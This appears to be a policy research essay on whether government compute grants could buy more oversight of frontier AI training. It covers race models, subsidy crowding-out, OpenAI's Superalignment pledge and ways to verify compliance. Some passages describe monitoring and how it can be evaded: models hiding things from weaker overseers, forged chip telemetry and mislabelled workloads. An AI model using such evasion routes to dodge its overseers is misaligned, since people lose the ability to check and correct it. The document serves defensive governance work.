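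Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they divide their computing. If research takes half of Anthropic's $40 billion a year, 6% of that half is $1.2 billion, nearly twice the combined value of NAIRR, Isambard-AI and the first-phase gigafactory purchases.

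The 6% figure is only a rough guide. It covers a single week, Anthropic measured it internally, and "safety work" may include a lot besides checking outputs during training while leaving out checks that the company regards as ordinary product development. But the figure suggests that a maximum Sovereign AI grant, worth $2 million, would pay for about 15 hours of the safety computing that Anthropic already does. Proposal (a), paying the extra oversight costs of frontier training, would need a far larger programme.

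Public compute is much larger relative to a smaller developer's budget. A year of Isambard-AI is worth two-thirds of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the year to September 2025. If oversight added 20% to that spending, it would cost $28 million, or about 14 million GPU-hours, which is 30% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. MiniMax's models trail the frontier, but it is a serious commercial developer. A government could therefore afford to pay for close supervision of a whole research programme at a company of this size.

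### Will planned expansion close the gap?

Governments are planning much more computing, so the comparison could be unfair to programmes that have barely started. Britain intends to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. OpenAI's capacity grew faster, roughly quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025.

The twentyfold increase would give AIRR about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of what OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI doubles its capacity every year until the end of 2030, half its recent rate, AIRR's capacity will fall from 0.37% to 0.23% of OpenAI's despite this expansion.

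The EU's plans are bigger but later, with no large site likely to open before the second half of 2028. At their minimum sizes after expansion, the seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity, and governments would control only part of that. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an illustration, which would mean at least 11 million H100-equivalents even if chips became no more efficient. The EU's first-phase purchases would then fall from 0.9% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 to 0.14% at the end of 2027, before the first large site opened.

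If the EU funds the second phase in full, it would raise total purchases to €10 billion, including national matching. Spread over five years, that is about $2.3 billion a year, still less than 5% of OpenAI's budget for 2026.

Public money should also buy more computing over time, since AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Developers benefit just as much, so this doesn't change the ratio of public to frontier compute. Cheaper computing would still help if the amount needed for a useful oversight experiment stayed constant.

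The better argument for a narrowing gap is that the developers cannot keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their capacity grows a third faster than the world's, they will use about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the world's AI investment each year, which is already approaching $1 trillion.

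Money could run short sooner, because the largest developers depend on investors and lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that they are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits.

Even if they slowed to the pace of the whole industry, they would still grow faster than AIRR. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than three times the minimum planned size of all seven gigafactories after expansion.

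Much of the developers' growth is also under contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to computing and related infrastructure by November 2026, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The payments due by then average more than $100 billion a year, two and a half times its rate in the third quarter. Anthropic might renegotiate some of those contracts if its revenue disappoints, but even if it cancelled nine-tenths of them, it would still spend over four times as much each year as Britain plans to invest in AIRR at the end of the decade.

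## Would cheaper computing lead developers to oversee their models more?

A developer that gets cheaper computing can check its model more carefully, train a more capable one, or do some of both. A rival with the same discount has the same choice, and neither wants to fall behind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this situation to find when a lower price makes competition between developers safer.

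### How the model works

Each developer buys computing at a price r per unit and divides it between safety (X_s) and performance (X_p). Two formulas give the results:

- Performance is p = B·X_p^β. B is the developer's productivity, and β is how strongly performance responds to more computing.
- Safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ). A and α do the same jobs for safety work, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

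A high θ means a large alignment tax. θ can also be negative, for example if customers buy only systems that are both safe and capable, as they might with self-driving cars.

In the model, s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so the probability is s/(1 + s). If s is 4, that probability is 80%. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding one, the chance that neither causes one is 64%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

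A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost d. With σ as the chance of avoiding disaster, a developer's expected payoff in the main version is:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

A developer's spending on safety also protects its rivals, and its spending on performance lowers their chances of winning, so each developer has a reason to spend too little on safety. Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own spending. The equations have no simple general solution, so the researchers solved them by computer for many sets of values.

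### When a lower price makes disaster more likely

Putting the first formula into the second gives safety in terms of computing alone: s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ). If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, then:

s(cX_s, cX_p) = c^(α−θβ)·s(X_s, X_p)

Safety improves if α is greater than θβ and worsens if it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that each result grows with the square root of computing. If θ is 2, doubling both inputs multiplies s by about 0.71, which lowers a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 74%. If θ is 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies s by about 1.19, which raises the chance from 80% to 83%.

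That calculation keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers can change it when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies in that case. When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the formal claim and the algebra agree with the version here.) In the example with θ at 2, a developer that doubled its performance computing would have to quadruple its safety computing to stay as safe as before, and competition gives it little reason to do so.

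The answer therefore depends on θ, which is hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, which would suggest a low θ. But harmlessness in that sense mostly means refusing bad requests. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied suggest a high θ, since oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between the overseen model and its weaker overseer grew. θ probably differs between kinds of oversight. It would be low for checks that also improve the product and high for checks that have to catch a very capable model hiding something.

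The model also leaves out labour, which matters a good deal for oversight. General discounts on computing make human oversight relatively more expensive. In the invented example from earlier, an episode cost $0.20 without checks and $1.00 with them, including $0.50 for people. Halving the price of computing would cut these costs to $0.10 and $0.75, so a checked episode would cost 7.5 times as much as an unchecked one, up from five times.

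### Which developer should get the subsidy?

A government could also lower the price for only one developer. In the model, a large enough discount brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided that the developers would lose something in a disaster. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety. A smaller discount can do harm by making the race closer or pushing rivals to neglect safety.

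This result depends on a prize of fixed size. A developer that also valued reaching advanced AI sooner, or earned more from a better model, would keep spending on performance even without a rival. The policy would also create a near-monopoly with public money.

The effects of smaller subsidies depend on θ and on which developers can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and gave one or both of them computing at half price. If θ is moderately high, the best policy is to subsidise only the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. If θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is best, though subsidising the leader is still better than subsidising the laggard. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is worse than subsidising the laggard, because both would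 otherwise have invested in safety and the laggard now has to skimp on it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is the better of the two whenever θ is above −1.

Even half price would be a very large subsidy in practice. For OpenAI it would cost about $25 billion in 2026.

In the model, a government should favour the developer that takes safety more seriously only in some cases. Suppose two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The government does better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is harder if their views are far enough apart, but this can make things worse if they differ only a little.

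The result can also reverse if being careful means expecting a disaster to do more damage. Subsidising the careful developer then pushes its less careful rival to cut corners to keep up, whereas subsidising the less careful one eases that pressure and doesn't lead the careful developer to cut its own safety spending by much. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the less careful developer was safer under many of the values they tried.

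Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically but did not prove them. They chose sets of values that seemed likely, solved the model for each, and accepted a claim if it held every time.

Newer work also suggests that a trailing firm's behaviour matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms and a safety standard that rises steadily as research advances. In one pattern it describes, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of the standard and then pauses until the standard or the follower catches up. A subsidy that helped the follower catch up would shorten the leader's pause.

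*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simple race. A safe move cost 1 and took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move was free and worth 1.5 steps. The final prize was 100, and the race lasted nine rounds on average. Players took more risks when they were behind. This is a reason to worry about any subsidy that gives one developer a modest lead, although players in a game have much less to lose than a company does.

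### A grant is different from a lower price

In the Jensen model, a subsidy lowers the price of every unit of computing. Public programmes usually give a fixed number of GPU-hours instead, and a large developer might not respond to that. It would still pay the market price for the last chip it rented, so it could take the grant, rent a little less, and keep the money it saved.

The largest developers rent computing on this scale. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

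A developer that cannot get enough chips would use a computing grant to do more computing, rather than to spend less on its own. Anthropic has said that demand for its computing has historically exceeded what it had. Earmarking the grant for oversight often fails to direct the extra computing there, because the developer can move its own computing from oversight to other work.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and plans to use 10 for oversight and 90 for capability work. A government gives it 5 more that it may use only for oversight. The developer can use those 5 for checks it was going to do anyway and move 5 of its own units to capability work. It would then be following the rule while doing no more oversight than it had planned.

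An earmark binds (changes what the developer does) only when the grant is larger than the amount of computing the developer would use for oversight if the grant were unrestricted. The next table assumes that the developer always wants to use 10% of its total computing for oversight.

| Grant | Oversight it would choose freely | Oversight it does | Extra oversight | Extra capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
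| 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The earmark starts to constrain the developer when the grant reaches about 11 units. Below that, nine-tenths of the grant in effect goes to capability work. Above it, every further unit adds to oversight, but the developer has already moved all 10 of its own units from oversight to capability work.

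For a frontier developer, the threshold is very high. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. If that share held all year and research computing cost the company $20 billion a year, an earmark for safety work in general would constrain its spending only above about $1.3 billion.

A narrower earmark can change how much oversight a developer does at a much smaller size. If the developer had no plans to use debate in training, a grant of 5 units for debate would add 5 units of debate. The developer might still cut another check that it thought debate had made unnecessary.

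The effect also depends on how the developer uses the freed computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's computing between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to any of these. If an oversight grant freed chips and the company used them to serve customers, it would earn more, but its next model would not arrive sooner. The danger that Jensen and colleagues describe arises when the company uses the chips for capability research.

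A discount that applies only to oversight avoids part of the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents such as bad advice to customers, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. When the provider does more training, each firm cuts its own by an equally useful amount, so the total stays the same until the provider does more than the firm originally wanted. Free safety training would presumably have the same effect. Lowering the firms' cost of safety training, however, raises the total. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, halving the cost of that data leads a firm to aim for about 41% more of it.

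Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, where a firm would bear only part of the harm, so the 41% figure can't be applied to frontier training. But the difference between the two kinds of subsidy should also apply there. A discount makes each extra check cheaper, while a fixed grant may only pay for checks the company already wanted. Canada's higher rate for Canadian suppliers works like a discount.

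### Computing time or cash?

Whether a programme provides free computing or money can matter a lot to a university group or a small company, but it matters little to a frontier developer that rents its chips, since that developer can rent less and keep the money it saves.

At the invented costs used earlier, $0.30 of AI oversight and $0.50 of human checks per episode, a group with $100,000 can oversee 125,000 episodes if someone else covers the ordinary training. Another $100,000 in cash would raise that to 250,000. If the group instead receives $100,000 of computing time, it can spend all its own money on human checks, which covers 200,000 episodes. AI oversight of those episodes uses only $60,000 of the computing time, and the other $40,000 goes unused unless the group can run more AI checks on each episode.

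When people check only one episode in a thousand, human checks cost an average of $0.05 per episode. Either grant lets the group oversee about 571,000 episodes, because computing makes up most of the cost. Computing time is as useful as cash for methods that need little labour, but less useful for other methods.

Offering computing time rather than cash helps direct support to the groups that need it. A company with hundreds of thousands of its own chips gains little from a shared machine with a queue and unfamiliar security rules, so it may not bother to apply, while a group with no chips will. Both would apply for cash, and officials would have to work out which of them needed the help.

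### Do research subsidies replace private money?

The best evidence on crowding out comes from older subsidies for research and development (R&D), most of them in cash. A company's spending after a grant is weak evidence of the grant's effect, because strong applicants might have grown anyway. Good studies therefore compare companies that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity.

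Much of this research concerns Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), an American programme that gives grants to small companies. An early study by Wallsten (2000) compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992. According to slides published by the National Academies, the study found that the awards had no measurable effect on employment and crowded out the companies' own R&D.

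*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used rankings of applicants to the Department of Energy's part of the programme and reached a more favourable conclusion. A first award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%. Awards also increased patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies short of money.

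The follow-up awards of $1 million did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of Howell's research, reports no measurable effect except a small one on patents. Almost 40% of the first-round winners didn't apply for the larger award, and many of those had attracted venture capital. The rules apparently put them off, since a company could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. Strict conditions on computing time could drive away the best applicants in the same way.

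The same summary reports that awards seemed to crowd out private investment at larger companies that won many of them. In the US Air Force's part of SBIR, winning an award had no measurable effect on patents, venture capital or military use when the Air Force specified the technology it wanted in detail, but improved all three when companies could propose their own ideas. An earmark for one named oversight method would be easier to enforce, but it could fund the wrong method.

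Subsidies can also lead people to relabel what they were already doing. Many American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, individuals who put money into young companies. The credits increased the number of such investments by about 18% without detectably increasing the number of jobs or high-tech firms, partly because company insiders and founders' relatives claimed them for kinds of investments that were already common. A developer could similarly call its ordinary quality checks "oversight".

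Evidence from Europe is mixed. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied a programme in northern Italy that funded every proposal above a certain score. They found no significant increase in investment overall, but small companies did invest more. In Britain, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* studied a change in the company size limit for more generous tax relief. A 1% fall in the cost of R&D led companies near the limit to do about 2.6% more of it, probably because they were fairly small and short of cash.

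Small companies don't always respond best to subsidies. Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2023) found that Italian subsidies for general investment were more cost-effective at large firms, though young firms did better than old ones of the same size. They mainly studied jobs, which may respond differently from research.

Public funding can even bring in more private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in defence spending, which governments make largely for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. This helps a government that wants more R&D of any kind, but it could be bad for oversight, since the extra private money might all go into making models more capable.

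None of these programmes subsidised a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. The favourable results come mostly from companies that could not otherwise have paid for the work, and frontier developers do not have that problem. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic leases Google-designed chips through a separate company that borrows to buy them. Lenders accepted some of the risk that Anthropic would stop paying, even without a guarantee from the chipmaker Broadcom. A company that can finance chips this way doesn't need a small public grant to afford an oversight check it wants to run.

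### Should governments reward safe developers or punish unsafe ones?

A subsidy could depend on how a developer behaves. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used a model of a technology race to compare rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

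If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome in the model depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above 78%, developers take precautions without any incentive. When it is below 33%, everyone in the model is better off if developers take the risk. In between, all the developers would be better off taking precautions, but competition leads them not to. A government would want to step in within this middle range.

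In the model, a reward makes a safe developer faster and a punishment makes an unsafe one slower. Free computing for a developer that has shown it oversees its models closely would be such a reward. In the model, other safe developers give the rewards and punishments, which slows them down. This weakens rewards because a safe developer does better if it leaves the rewarding to others, a problem a government would not have.

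Rewards help only if they are efficient, meaning that they add more speed to the rival than the developer giving them loses. Suppose a developer gives up 1.5 units of its own speed to add 3 to a safe rival's. Developers that reward each other can then hold out against unsafe ones when the risk of disaster is above about 44%, instead of 78%. Punishment works even when it is inefficient, and in the middle range it usually does at least as well as rewards.

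Unlike rewards, strong punishment stops developers from taking risks that are worth taking when the chance of disaster is low. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how high that chance is, and that punishment may work better once it is clearly high. However, a disaster in their model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, fewer risks would be worth taking and the case for punishment would be stronger.

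The Jensen model includes no reward for good behaviour, since developers can spend any discount however they like. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, describes price changes alone as not especially promising. It suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### Would more safety work just speed up the race?

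A subsidy that increased safety work could still lose some of its benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At the start, they put 50% of their computing into capability research and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an assumption rather than an estimate.

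If a rule made every developer put 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. It wouldn't fall further because the developers would feel safer and raise capability research to 75%. The chance would be 4.1% under an agreement that also set the best common pace for all three developers. The increase in capability research is probably exaggerated, because 25% and 75% leave nothing for customers. The developers in Gan's model ignore income from customers when they choose, which no real company could afford to do.

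Gan also examined the effect of making safety research more productive, the aim of proposal (b). A 25% improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remained, which is encouraging for research on cheaper or better oversight.

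The results are less encouraging for paying a single developer to be careful. When one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three did the same, the chance would be 6%.

### Where would a subsidy add the most oversight?

The case for a subsidy is strongest when the recipient is short of money and has not used the method before, and when extra computing greatly improves safety. A university group testing a new form of debate could meet all three conditions. It has no existing oversight spending to cut, and it is unlikely to use the computing to race other developers.

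The public-good argument for funding research is stronger when a method is expensive to develop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, partly because the costs come upfront. Suppose a new check would cost $10 million to develop, and each of five developers would then gain $3 million from using it, after running costs. No developer would pay for the work alone, even though the five would gain $15 million between them. If a public programme paid for it and published the method, all five would have a reason to adopt it without further subsidy.

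Researchers are more likely to publish their work if the money is public. The NBER summary reports that researchers at 22 American universities published less, particularly basic research, and became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent after they lost federal funding. This was partly because they turned to private funders who wanted to own the results. A university group that relied on a frontier developer for its computing could face similar pressure to keep a useful oversight method private.

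## Could a programme require oversight in return for compute, and check it?

A programme could require oversight by adding little more than a new clause to the terms of its computing grants. It is harder to word the clause so that a recipient can't satisfy it by relabelling work it already planned to do, and to check afterwards whether the recipient complied.

### Conditions on the granted time

An earmark would let the recipient use the public machine only for oversight jobs, such as running critics, judges or debates. Officials could check the operator's logs to see which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. A company could follow the rule without doing more oversight by moving its existing checks onto the public machine, which is the crowding-out problem from the previous section. It could also break the rule by describing other work as oversight.

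The operator could prevent some of this by running an approved judge itself and granting calls to that judge instead of GPU-hours. Officials would then know that all the granted compute went on judging. But a company could still use the verdicts only to make a better coding model. It would also have to send its model's answers to the operator's machines, which some companies would refuse to do.

### Conditions on the recipient's own spending

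A matching rule would require the recipient to pay for some oversight itself, perhaps a dollar for every dollar of public computing. Officials would check invoices and payroll records. A company that already spent $1 million a year on oversight could count that as its match for a $1 million grant, so the rule should count only spending above the previous year's level.

The government could also require recipients to spend their matching contribution on human checks. Under the invented figures used earlier, overseeing 200,000 training episodes costs $60,000 in computing and $100,000 in human checks. The programme could supply the computing if the recipient paid for the checks. It is also easier to tell what work was done from a labelling company's invoice than from a cloud bill.

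A clause against cuts would require the recipient to maintain its own oversight spending. Under a similar rule in American education law, a school district that receives certain federal grants must normally keep its own spending at or above 90% of the previous year's. The programme would check compliance using audited accounts. A recipient could get round the clause by cutting its oversight spending before the baseline year or by widening its definition of oversight afterwards.

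Growth would weaken the clause even if nobody cheated. Suppose a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for oversight, and its total then grows to 400. It could still comply by keeping oversight at 10 units, although oversight's share would have fallen from 10% to 2.5%.

A minimum share for oversight would deal with growth, but it requires reliable figures for both oversight and total computing. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work increased the computing used for that work by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If such a system covered a quarter of a company's computing, the company could truthfully report 20% for the monitored work or a little under 5% for all its computing. OpenAI also introduced its system without a subsidy, so a government that had paid it to reach that level would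 have gained no extra oversight.

A minimum share can also reward waste. The DecomposeRL project replaced a large judge with several small ones and lost little accuracy. A company that did the same could fall below its required share by becoming more efficient.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set itself a target of this kind in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, partly through scalable oversight. OpenAI promised the effort, over four years, 20% of the computing it had "secured to date".

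OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a daily.dev summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

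One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, in which case OpenAI would not yet have been behind when it closed the team.

The words "to date" matter even more, because OpenAI's capacity, measured by the power of its data centres, roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. If "secured" meant chips already in use, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by devoting 20% of its 2023 total to the problem, which would have been only about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025.

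It was also unclear whose work counted. OpenAI had said that it expected many teams to contribute, but that work on the safety of current products was separate and additional. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as at least 20% of computing for safety efforts across the entire company, a much broader category.

A government contract could settle most of this in advance. It could list the work that counts, set the target as a share of current computing, and require quarterly reports, although the company would still supply the figures.

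### Conditions on plans, testing and publication

Under a published oversight plan, a company receiving compute would state in advance what share of training episodes a judge will see, how often people will check the judge, and what happens when a check fails. Officials would see the plan and a later report on how the company carried it out. The company could evade the condition by writing a plan so vague that it would be impossible to violate.

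Even a precise condition may achieve only what it literally requires. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation controlling it would appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners critical of the company, judged that this met the minimum but not the intent. A government that wanted more independence would have had to require more such directors.

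In an outside evaluation, the recipient would give an independent group access to the finished model before release, and officials would see the group's report. This could expose a badly supervised model even if the recipient's records looked perfect, but it could not establish how much checking took place during training. The recipient might choose a lenient evaluator, restrict the evaluator's access, or change the model after the test. It might also use the model internally and never release it.

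OpenAI has already accepted similar oversight without a subsidy. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, a dispute process, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A public programme could adapt these terms for startups that have never had an outside assessor.

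Open publication is the easiest condition to check, because anyone can see whether a paper and its code are available. Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities might require users to publish their findings and share trained models, while allowing commercial uses later. But a reluctant company could publish late or leave out details needed to repeat the work. The condition suits proposal (b), research that makes oversight cheaper or better, because publication is how other developers benefit from that research.

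### Repayment

A repayment clause gives recipients some reason to keep the other conditions. A recipient can't hand back used GPU-hours, so the contract has to set a price for them in advance. Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. If breaking a condition saves a startup $500,000 and the penalty is to repay a $2 million grant, the penalty outweighs the savings only if the chance of detection is above 25%. At a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be more than $5 million, which many startups could not pay.

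If officials release the grant in instalments, they don't have to recover money from a company that has already spent it. If they gave out a million GPU-hours in four equal parts, a startup caught breaking the rules during the first would lose the remaining 750,000 hours, worth about $1.5 million. AIRR's Innovator route already withheld most of a grant until a new team had proved that it could use the machine.

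### What can the operator of a public machine see?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of check on computing. Compute accounting measures how much computing a job used. Workload classification identifies the type of job, such as training a model or running a finished one. Detailed workload verification examines the model or data itself.

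Commercial cloud companies already hold much of what the first two require. The table draws on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), for which Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and studied their privacy policies.

| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | Yes | Who used which chips, and for how long |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Whether a large job looks like training or running a model |
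| Chip activity and memory use | Some do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and settings | No, by design | What the job was computing |

Customers can hardly falsify billing data, so it is good evidence of how much time they used. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged detailed verification impossible unless the provider looked directly at the customer's code or data. They thought "confidential computing", which can prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually change this. A public operator could ask users to label each job and keep a copy of its code, but users could mislabel their jobs.

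*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a system that separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, without seeing the model or its data. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. On a shared machine, users would find it hard to tamper with the readings because the operator controls the underlying software.

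An operator could use this to detect training on a grant meant only for running judges. About 3% of the non-training work in the study looked like training. If the same rate applied to whole jobs, the operator would wrongly flag around 30 of every 1,000 honest ones, so it should ask the grant holder about a flagged job before imposing a penalty.

### The same critic can serve two purposes

Suppose a company is training a coding model and uses a critic model to review its answers. One week the company prompts the critic to look for code that conceals what it does, which is oversight. The next week it prompts the critic to look for code that runs slowly, which is mostly product development. The billing, power and memory records would look much the same in both weeks, because the critic, the chips and the amount of text are the same. The two weeks differ in the critic's instructions and in how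 the company uses its reviews.

Reading the instructions would help but would not always settle the matter, because a critic that looks for errors in reasoning can make a model both more honest and more capable, and the company may want both.

A condition would be easier to check if it described an action instead of a purpose. For example, it could require a judge with agreed instructions to score at least a fifth of all training episodes, and require the company to discard any episode that failed. An inspector with access to the training records could check both requirements without guessing at the company's motives.

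*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do such checks without revealing the developer's secrets to the inspector. The developer keeps a detailed transcript of its training. The inspector chooses parts of it, and a computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs them and reports whether the training followed the agreed rules. The proposal was for limits on very large training runs, but it could apply to a rule about judges.

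The inspector would need to check only a small sample. If a company had faked 5% of the judgements it claimed, re-checking 60 chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time, however many it had claimed in total. People could also read the same 60 to see whether the judge was generally careless, which would cost $3,000 at the invented price of $50 a check. They would probably miss a failure that happened once in 10,000 episodes.

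### Work on private machines

A clause against cuts, a minimum share and a matching rule all depend on what the recipient does on other machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that an inspector can account for a developer's computing only by establishing the total separately. If the inspector knows how many chips a company has and that they ran almost continuously, the company must declare all its jobs to account for those hours. The operator of a public machine knows the total for that machine but knows nothing about the recipient's other computing.

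Even an honest company may declare fewer operations than its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest company could hide other work in a gap of that size.

Rented chips are easier to count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so their cloud suppliers could confirm how much computing each company used, if the developers agreed. Every supplier would have to take part, since a developer could otherwise move work to one that didn't. Even then, each company would decide how much of its computing to call oversight.

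A developer that runs its own machines also controls the software that reports their readings, and could forge those readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current AI chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed the software by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. Using five-second recordings, they distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested only one chip, and they expect real use to require physical access and probably constant on-site monitoring.

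That would be far out of proportion to a $2 million grant. It would also raise concerns about privacy and trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) discusses these concerns and warns that some designs could enable far-reaching control of AI chips. Even a perfect probe would not reveal what a critic was for. For work on private machines, a public programme would have to rely on audited accounts and penalties for false statements.

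### When would a developer accept the terms?

A developer will accept a conditional grant only if it is worth more than it costs to comply:

v·H > a + d + o

- H is the number of GPU-hours, and v is what each one is worth to the developer.
- a is the cost of keeping records, writing reports and paying auditors.
- d is the cost of disclosure, such as a rival learning how the developer trains its models.
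- o is the cost of oversight it would not otherwise do, including any delay, minus the benefit to its product.

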